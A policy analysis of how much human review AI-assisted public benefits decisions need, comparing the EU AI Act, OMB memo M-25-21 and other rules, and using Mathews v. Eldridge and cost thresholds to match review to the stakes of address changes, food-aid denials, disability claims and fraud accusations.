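The AI Act exempts Annex III systems that perform only a narrow procedural or preparatory task, unless they profile people. The European Commission's *Draft Guidelines on the classification of high risk AI Annex III* (2026) illustrate which systems would qualify for this exemption. The consultation closed in July, and the Commission had not adopted a final version by 20 November.

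| Tool in a benefits office | Draft classification |
|---|---|
| Recommends to a case handler whether to grant unemployment benefit | High-risk |
| Flags applications for a person to check for fraud | High-risk |
| Sets the order in which staff handle applications | High-risk if it also assesses eligibility |
| Answers a case handler's legal questions about a specific claim | High-risk |
| Answers factual questions about the file, such as the applicant's age | Exempt if the handler has to check |
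| Summarises medical reports | Exempt if the handler has to review the relevant information |
| Translates applications | Exempt |
| Suggests which official should take the case | Not a listed use |

The Commission interprets influence broadly. It treats systems that flag possible fraud as high-risk because a flag can lead to delay, suspension or refusal, even though a person decides whether there was fraud. It also includes systems that grant benefits, because the authority may reclaim money awarded by mistake. If an EU country used AI to adopt Scotland's approve-only approach, the system would therefore still be high-risk.

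The exemption for summaries is harder to defend. It assumes that the case handler also reads the underlying reports, but if she always did, the summary would save her little time. An agency can require this reading in its manual, but staff with 10 minutes per file may not do it. HHS put summaries in its lowest tier for much the same reason, so its choice is open to the same doubt.

### The US budget office's 2025 memo

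OMB's April 2025 memo, M-25-21, governs federal agencies' own use of AI, so it covers the Social Security Administration's disability decisions but not decisions by the state agencies that run SNAP, Medicaid and unemployment insurance. AI is "high-impact" if its output is a principal basis for a decision with legal or similarly significant effects, whether or not a person oversees the decision. OMB presumes that AI used in federal benefits decisions is high-impact.

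An agency has to test such a system before launch, assess its impact, monitor it, train its operators and provide suitable human oversight. People harmed by a decision should have access to timely human review and a chance to appeal, where appropriate. The memo permits all three forms of review but does not define meaningful review. Biden's version also required agencies to notify people harmed by an AI-influenced decision and, where practicable, to let them opt out in favour of a human. OMB dropped both as separate requirements.

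Agencies had until April 2026 to comply or stop using the system. An agency's chief AI officer can waive a requirement in writing if meeting it would increase overall risk or create an unacceptable obstacle to critical operations. The officer can also decide that a use presumed to be high-impact is not. The agency reports waivers to OMB and publishes a summary, but checking compliance still depends mainly on what agencies report about themselves.

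### How the rules compare

| Rule | Forms of review it allows | What it requires of the reviewer | Evidence of compliance |
|---|---|---|---|
| GDPR, Article 22 | All three, but full automation needs a legal basis | Regulators' guidelines: authority, competence, all relevant data | Court cases, mostly outside benefits |
| UK 2025 Act | All three, with a person on request | "Meaningful" involvement, not defined | In force only since February 2026 |
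| Finland's 2023 rules | Automation of rule-bound issues, with reconsideration by an official | No standard | The law itself followed an ombudsman's criticism |
| SNAP merit staffing | Co-pilot review, then a hearing | Public employment | Audits test the result and not the review |
| Canada's directive | All three at Levels I and II, co-pilot review above | Makes the final decision | Departments score themselves |
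| Germany, section 31a | Automation with escalation | No standard | No duty to audit the sorting |
| EU AI Act | All three, if someone can intervene | Competence, training, authority, awareness of automation bias | None before December 2027 |
| OMB memo M-25-21 | All three | Suitable training | Agencies report on themselves |

The EDPS defines oversight as meaningful only if it improves the quality of decisions. These rules describe who the reviewer is and what she may do, but none requires that her review improve decisions. An agency can satisfy most of them without knowing whether she has ever caught an error.

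### The dispute over on-off triggers

Several of these rules impose a fixed set of duties once a use of AI counts as "rights-impacting", "high-impact" or "high-risk". Martin and colleagues object that risk varies more within benefits casework than between benefits and other fields, so a regulator learns little from a label for the whole field. They were criticizing OMB's 2023 draft, which covered any AI that would "control or meaningfully influence" a benefits decision but did not specify how much influence counted as meaningful. An official anxious to comply could have applied the same impact assessment, public consultation, fallback process and opt-out to software that turns a scanned form into text.

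Some scholars argue that public consultation makes sense before a state automates decisions, but not for a tool that finds documents in a file. They take from *Mathews v. Eldridge* the lesson that the amount of procedure should depend on the risk. OMB's final 2024 memo narrowed the definition and eased some of the duties, partly on the advice of some of these scholars, but they still criticised it for sorting every system into one of two categories.

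The agency or the company selling a tool usually judges where it falls on the spectrum, and both save money by judging it harmless. SCHUFA and Austria's employment service each argued that somebody else made the decision. In 2023 more than 100 civil society groups asked EU legislators to remove the AI Act's exemption for minor tasks, because developers would decide for themselves whether the rules applied to them. The legislators kept it, but providers who use the exemption have to document their reasoning and register the system. Under the 2026 regulation, the registration form no longer includes a short summary of why the provider considers its system not to be high-risk. Authorities can still demand the documentation, but a claimant's lawyer will learn less from the register.

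An all-or-nothing legal test is crude, but outsiders can tell whether it has been met. This helps claimants, who cannot inspect the software. The benefit is smaller for tools like text recognition, where an agency has little to hide and extra procedure is clearly a burden. The hard cases are summaries, fraud flags and recommendations, because their influence depends on how staff use them.

The SCHUFA test suggests a way to combine the two positions for those tools, because it depends on how much staff rely on a tool, not on how the product is labelled. Its drawback is that an agency learns the extent of that reliance only after staff have used the tool. The EDPS's presumption of automation could fill this gap if the law adopted it. An agency would start with the full set of duties for any tool that recommends or flags, and could shed some of them by showing, from a random audit and seeded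 errors, that its caseworkers reject bad advice. The agency would have to produce the evidence, and a regulator could check it.

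## Matching the form of review to what is at stake

Legal labels such as "high-risk" can cover almost every benefits decision, but a misspelled address does far less harm than a false accusation of fraud. An agency therefore needs to choose a form of review based on how a mistake in the particular decision would affect the person.

### The parts of the stakes

How much a loss matters to a household depends on its income and on how soon the loss affects it. A $200 loss is a fifth of monthly income for a household living on $1,000 and a twentieth for one living on $4,000. A family that loses food aid may run short of food within days, while an error that affects next year's payment leaves time to fix it.

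Back pay fully repairs some mistakes, but it cannot undo an eviction, and sometimes it comes too late to help. The Contrarian's opinion article *The Algorithm Said No* describes Omega Young, a cancer patient in Indiana. In 2009 the state's automated system cut off her benefits because she missed an appointment while in hospital, and her appeal succeeded the day after she died.

Some decisions are also harder to contest than others. A claimant can disprove a wrong wage figure with a pay slip, but she cannot easily prove that she never meant to deceive anyone.

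How much judgement a rule requires helps determine whether software or a caseworker is more likely to be right. The packer's earnings test requires little judgement, while the dispute over how her job ended requires a lot.

### Mathews v. Eldridge

American courts weigh similar things when they decide how much procedure the Constitution requires before an agency takes a benefit away. The test comes from *Mathews v. Eldridge*, whose text the Social Security Administration's *SSR 76-23c* (1976) reprints. It has three factors:

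- the private interest that the decision affects
- the risk that the existing procedure will wrongly take that interest away, and the probable value of extra safeguards
- the government's interest, including the money and staff time that extra safeguards would use

The escalation formula, (*p* − *h*) × *L* > *c*, involves nearly the same tradeoff. The harm *L* corresponds to the private interest, *p* − *h* to the value of a further check, and *c* to the burden on the government. The Court put no numbers on the factors, though, and it also counted the money an agency pays to ineligible people while they wait for a hearing, which the formula omits.

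Eldridge had received disability insurance since 1968. In 1972 he answered a questionnaire, and the state agency collected reports from his doctor and a psychiatric consultant. It then told him it thought his disability had ended. He could reply in writing but could have a hearing only after the payments stopped. He argued that *Goldberg v. Kelly* entitled him to one beforehand.

The Court disagreed, partly because people losing disability insurance were likely to be less needy than people losing welfare. In *Goldberg v. Kelly* (1970), the U.S. Supreme Court had stressed that ending welfare may deprive an eligible person of "the very means by which to live while he waits". Eligibility for disability insurance depends on health and work record, so a recipient might have savings, have a working spouse, or qualify for food stamps. The Court still accepted that the wait for a decision after a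 hearing exceeded a year and that the hardship could be significant.

The two programmes also relied on different evidence. Welfare disputes often depended on whether somebody was telling the truth, and many recipients could not write well enough to make their case on paper. Disability decisions usually depended on doctors' reports, which the Court thought a reader could judge without a hearing. It added that nearly everyone would ask for a hearing if payments continued until it was held, and that the cost might "come out of the pockets of the deserving".

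Eldridge's supporters pointed out that 58.6% of appealed reconsideration decisions were reversed. The Court preferred to look at all terminations, of which the agency or a judge reversed 12.2%, or 3.3% excluding mistakes already fixed at reconsideration. It treated the figures as relevant but not decisive, because claimants could add new evidence on appeal. Counting only appealed decisions can overstate the error rate, but counting all terminations can understate it by assuming that every termination nobody appealed was correct.

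Justice William Brennan noted in his dissent that the Eldridges had lost their home to foreclosure and their furniture to repossession, and that the whole family was sleeping in one bed. Even a programme meant for people with other resources can have recipients who have none.

The balance may also have shifted since 1976. *Adaptable Due Process* points out that recipients with jobs may have to miss work to attend a hearing, that automated determinations are hard to challenge, and that cuts to legal aid have left few people with a lawyer. On this view, courts may need to weigh the factors again for welfare. The two rulings concern when a hearing must take place and don't settle whether software may make the first decision, but their differences help show where a person is needed early.

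### The same 10,000 claimants under each form

The table applies the earlier worked examples to 10,000 eligible claimants, 500 of whom the software alone would wrongly deny. It splits automation with escalation into two versions, one that sends staff the software's lowest-confidence cases and one that lets the software approve claims but not deny them. In every row, 10% of wrongly denied claimants appeal, and 80% of those appeals succeed.

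| Form of review | Wrongful denials before appeals | Left after appeals | Human reviews before appeals | Speed | Who has to find the errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Appeals-based | 500 | 460 | None | Immediate decision, but a correction can take months | The claimant |
| Co-pilot | 540 | 497 | 10,000 | Everybody waits for a caseworker | The caseworker, in every file |
| Escalation by confidence | 320 | 294 | 2,000 | 8,000 decided at once | Staff in the files they receive, claimants in the rest |
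| Escalation of every denial | 100 | 92 | 500 | 9,500 approved at once | Staff, in every proposed denial |

The last row looks best partly because of its assumptions. Staff in that row catch 80% of wrongful denials, while co-pilot caseworkers catch 30%. If both caught 30%, sending only denials to staff would leave 350 wrongful denials before appeals, and co-pilot review would leave 540. The difference is the 190 correct approvals that co-pilot caseworkers turn into denials. Staff who review only denials never open those files, so they can't make that mistake.

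The table also leaves out ineligible applicants. If the 3,000 from the earlier example are included, staff who check every denial have 2,850 more files to read, and the software's 150 wrong approvals go through. Staff would see all 150 only under co-pilot review.

The figures for escalation by confidence assume a single level of harm. With a $25 review and a 5% staff error rate, the threshold was 17.5% for a harm of $200, 9.2% for $600 and about 5.1% for $20,000. It hardly changes once the harm exceeds a few thousand dollars.

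High stakes therefore justify better reviews more than they justify extra ones. Suppose an agency spends another $225 on a review, which pays for more than five hours of a caseworker's time at $40 an hour. If a mistake does $20,000 of harm, the extra time is worthwhile if it cuts the caseworker's chance of error by just over one percentage point. It can never be worthwhile for a mistake that does $200 of harm, because the time costs more than the harm it could prevent.

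Four common kinds of decision differ on each part of the stakes.

| Decision | Loss relative to income | How soon it bites | Does back pay repair it? | Can the claimant contest it? | Judgement needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Address change or routine renewal | Small if nothing else goes wrong | Weeks or months | Usually | Yes, once she notices | Very little |
| Food-aid denial | Large | Days | Partly | Hard while short of food | Some |
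| Disability assessment | Large, often for years | Weeks | Partly | Yes, but slowly | A great deal |
| Fraud accusation | Can exceed a year's income | When collection starts | Often not | Hard, because it concerns intent | A great deal |

### An address change or a routine renewal

Automation with escalation suits address changes and renewals where reliable data show that the person still qualifies. Software can process these and pass conflicting records to staff. Medicaid renewals already work roughly this way, but federal law requires a public employee to certify SNAP renewals.

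A renewal is no longer routine when the software proposes to end the benefit. The Center on Budget and Policy Priorities' *Procedural Hurdles Deny Many Households in Need of SNAP Food Assistance* describes a study by Jason Cook, Elizabeth Cox and Chloe East that used about a decade of one state's records. The state denied two in five renewals, and more than 80% of those denials were procedural. Most households without earnings were probably still eligible, but they were just as likely as households with earnings to lose benefits this way. Re-enrolling a family takes an agency much more work than renewing its case, so a phone call before closing the file could save money and prevent hardship.

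An address error can do more harm than it seems to. Suppose a wrong address does $200 of harm through a late payment, and one in five such errors also causes a family of three to miss its renewal letter and lose SNAP for three months. CBS News' *Millions of Americans are losing SNAP benefits* puts the average benefit at roughly $190 a month per person, so the family loses about $1,700. The expected harm of an address error rises to about $540, and the threshold falls from 17.5% to 9.6%. If an audit found that more than one in five errors led to lost benefits, the agency should send more address changes to staff, or at least stop closing cases when a letter goes unanswered.

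### A food-aid denial

Software should not be able to deny food aid, because losing it harms people within days and back payments come too late to prevent that. A caseworker should decide every proposed denial. Clear approvals should go through quickly, although in the US a public employee still has to certify them.

A confidence threshold is a weaker protection here. One person who goes three months without the average benefit loses about $570, and the software could deny her whenever its estimated chance of error was below roughly 9%. States have little evidence to test that estimate, because their audits provide much less information about denials than about payments.

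The caseworker also has to be able to contact the applicant. In the state that Cook, Cox and East studied, nearly two in three new applications were denied, and 35% of all applications failed for procedural reasons, almost as many as the state approved. A reviewer who only confirms that a document is missing will uphold nearly all of these procedural denials. The Contrarian describes Robert Austin, who was living in a car in El Paso with his young daughter in 2022 when Texas's automated system wrongly denied them food stamps. He phoned repeatedly but could not reach anyone who could explain why.

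If staff review poorly, checking proposed denials may not be worth the cost. In the worked example, staff check 3,350 proposed denials at a cost of about $84,000. If a wrongful denial does $600 of harm, they have to catch 140 of the 500 wrongful denials, or 28%, to justify that cost. The Los Angeles caseworkers, who were not allowed to look anything up, corrected only about a fifth of the chatbot's mistakes. For a family of three that loses six months of benefits, the harm is about $3,400 and the break-even catch rate is only 5%.

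A more ambitious objection is that software might decide better than staff. *Administrative Law's Fourth Settlement* (2026) argues that many adjudications are basically classification tasks, and that an agency could evaluate and correct one central AI system more rigorously than it could thousands of people. This argument is plausible, and it is a good reason to use AI to find wrongful denials by staff. It is a weaker reason to let software deny food aid alone, because a caseworker who reviews only the software's proposed denials cannot take benefits from anyone the software would have approved. This review takes staff time and slows decisions somewhat, and the caseworker may approve some people who do not qualify.

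### A disability assessment

Disability decisions need co-pilot review, in which the AI finds and organises records and a caseworker judges what the claimant can do. Payments may last for years, so $20,000 is a reasonable figure for the harm from a wrong decision, and a long, careful review is worth its cost. The caseworker should write down her own view before she sees any recommendation.

In *Eldridge*, the Court described the medical evidence as routine and well suited to written review. But it also noted that the agency ordered a new medical examination in about 30% to 40% of appealed cases, which suggests that many files were incomplete in a way that more careful reading could not fix.

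The US Department of Veterans Affairs (VA) introduced its Automated Decision Support tool in December 2021 to gather veterans' records and summarise medical evidence before a determination. The Beam, a newsroom at Arizona State University, found that the VA counted more than 66,000 errors in collecting evidence in fiscal 2021 and more than 329,000 in fiscal 2026 (*As Veterans Affairs expands automation, it commits more errors on veterans' claims*, KSL). Employees have complained that the tool misses key details in documents.

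The VA says there is no evidence that the tool causes errors. The totals cannot show whether it does, because they would also rise if more veterans filed claims or asked for a review. The VA could find out by comparing error rates for similar claims handled with and without the tool.

If the tool turned out to omit records, caseworkers should collect the evidence themselves until somebody fixed it. Evidence that the tool was reliable would justify more automation. Software could approve the clearest cases, such as a terminal illness that a specialist has confirmed, if audits showed that it rarely got them wrong. Refusals should stay with people for longer, because the records often lack the claimant's own account of a bad day.

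### A fraud accusation

Only an investigator should accuse a claimant of fraud, and only after contacting them and examining evidence of intent. Software can suggest which files to open. The Contrarian notes that the Computer Matching and Privacy Protection Act, a 1988 US law, already forbids agencies from cutting off people's benefits because of a computer match without first verifying the match and letting them respond.

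The harm can be very large, and refunds years later do not restore a credit record or a lost home. Michigan billed Khadija Cole about $23,500. According to Michigan Public, more than 1,000 of the people the state's software accused declared bankruptcy because they could not pay.

At $20,000, the formula would still let software make accusations if its error rate were below 5.1%. An estimate of that error rate would be hard to trust, because an agency can check a wage against a payroll record but usually has only its own earlier findings on intent. A model trained on those findings learns whom the agency used to accuse. Collection should also wait until any appeal is over, for the same reason that welfare payments in *Goldberg* had to continue until a hearing.

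Review by an investigator is not enough if she applies the same faulty method as the software, as Michigan's staff did when they relied on averaged wages. She needs the employer's weekly figures and the claimant's explanation, and someone else should check a sample of her findings.

Software should act before a person reviews the claims in one situation. Suppose 5,000 unemployment claims arrive overnight, all asking for payment into the same few bank accounts. Most of the people named probably never applied, and the money would be paid out before an investigator could check. An automatic hold makes sense if it lasts only a few days, does not count as a finding of fraud, and gives real claimants a quick way to prove their identity.

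### Harms without a price

All of these thresholds depend on putting a dollar value on harm, and many people would object to that. Soon after *Eldridge*, Jerry Mashaw raised a related complaint in *The Supreme Court's Due Process Calculus for Administrative Adjudication*, arguing that the Court focused on technique and neglected questions of value. Someone may deserve a hearing because officials owe her an explanation, even if the hearing is unlikely to change the result, and a formula that counts only errors leaves out that reason.

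Given this objection, an agency can sensibly use the formula to choose between reviewing 2,000 files and reviewing 3,000, but should not use it to decide whether a person accused of fraud may speak to somebody. A short list of decisions that always go to a person, whatever the estimated error, handles such cases better than a very large value of *L*, which changes the threshold by only a fraction of a point.

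An agency with limited staff still chooses which files nobody will read, even if it refuses to name a price. If it publishes a figure, claimants' groups can at least argue that it is too low.

They would often be right, because the same sum matters more to a poorer household. A $200 loss is more than the average monthly SNAP benefit per person. An agency could count each dollar lost by a very poor household as three, which would raise the harm from $200 to $600 and lower the threshold from 17.5% to 9.2%. The number three is arbitrary, but counting every dollar equally is also a choice, and it favours people who can absorb the loss.

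### Token signatures and delay

Many frameworks tie the level of human involvement to the stakes of the decision. *AI and Human Oversight* (2025) assigns one of three levels of oversight based on a decision's consequences and the model's influence on it. This gives agencies a sensible order of priority, but managers may satisfy the rule for high-stakes decisions with just a signature. *AllotNet* gives a person the final say in aid decisions but warns against treating human oversight as a guarantee.

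Requiring staff to sign off on fewer decisions can make each review more thorough. In the worked example, $25 buys about 37 minutes of review for each of the 3,350 proposed denials. If the agency spread the same hours over all 13,000 applications, staff would have less than 10 minutes for each. A label that requires review of every application can therefore weaken the review of denials. The agency should also use seeded errors to check whether 37 minutes is enough.

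Review also takes time, and the delay harms claimants. Justice Hugo Black made a version of this argument in his dissent from the U.S. Supreme Court ruling in *Goldberg*. He predicted that if the government could not easily stop payments, it would investigate new applicants exhaustively, and many would stay destitute while they waited. Martin and colleagues give a modern example of slow casework, writing that tens of thousands of veterans have died while awaiting approval of their applications for care.

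The harm from delay depends on who has to wait. Suppose human review takes two weeks, during which an average SNAP recipient goes without about $88. If caseworkers review every application, 10,000 eligible people wait for a total of about $880,000. If they review only proposed denials, 500 eligible people wait for a total of about $44,000.

The agency could pay people during the review, but the cost differs greatly between new and existing claimants. In the example, 2,850 of the 3,350 proposed denials of new applicants are correct, so two weeks of provisional payments would give ineligible people about $250,000 in order to pay eligible people $44,000 on time. Existing recipients have already qualified once, and many renewals fail only because of paperwork. If half the proposed terminations were wrong, half the money would go to people entitled to it. This is a practical argument for continuing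 payments while a termination is reviewed, and for reviewing new applications faster instead.

### Combined designs and who pays for them

The cases above suggest combining all three forms. Software approves clear claims, a caseworker decides every proposed denial, and anyone can appeal. An agency also needs to audit a random sample of approvals and denials, because otherwise nobody would look for the software's wrong approvals or measure how many wrongful denials staff let through.

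The staff time needed to review denials grows with the number of applications, but the time needed to audit a fixed number of cases does not. In the example, reviewing denials takes about 2,100 staff hours, and auditing 500 cases at four hours each takes 2,000. For an agency with 130,000 applications, the reviews would take about 21,000 hours and the audit would still take 2,000. Small agencies therefore have the most to gain from sharing auditors, especially if they use the same software.

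According to CBS News, American states' share of SNAP's administrative costs rose from 50% to 75% on 1 October 2026, so a $25 review that used to cost a state $12.50 now costs it $18.75. If the review prevents a wrongful denial, the state's payment error rate still doesn't improve.

Florida expects the new share to cost it $50 million more a year, according to WLRN's *Florida SNAP error rates are on the rise* (2026). The state's unofficial error rate for the fiscal year had risen slightly to 14.61% by May 2026. WLRN suggests that the legislature's effort to reduce errors with AI backfired, but the state signed the contract only in September, so those figures don't show whether the AI works.

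Arizona shows how the burden can shift to claimants. CBS News reports that the state's SNAP enrolment fell by 53% in a year, the steepest drop of any state, before recovering a little over the summer. *Some people who lost SNAP benefits may have been eligible* (Fischer, 2026) reports that the head of the state agency acknowledged some of those who lost benefits were probably eligible. The agency blames the speed of the federal changes, staff shortages and old technology.

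The agency still expects to miss the 6% target. KJZZ's *DES projects Arizona won’t avoid federal penalties caused by SNAP changes* (2026) reports that the agency projects an error rate of 8%, which would cost the state nearly $150 million, or $223 million if the rate does not improve. The agency has asked for another $12.2 million, about 8% of the smaller penalty. Much of the money would go to call centres and staff, and the agency warns of delays without it. People who answer phones and collect missing documents can prevent both payment errors and wrongful denials, so funding them may be a better use of money than another tool that looks only for overpayments.

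Arizona's attorney general and 20 others have asked incoming members of Congress to block the penalties or delay them for two years. A delay would give states time to hire staff and test their software, but it would not change their incentive to leave wrongful denials alone. To change that, Congress would have to count wrongful denials in the penalty or pay a larger share of the cost of reviewing denials.
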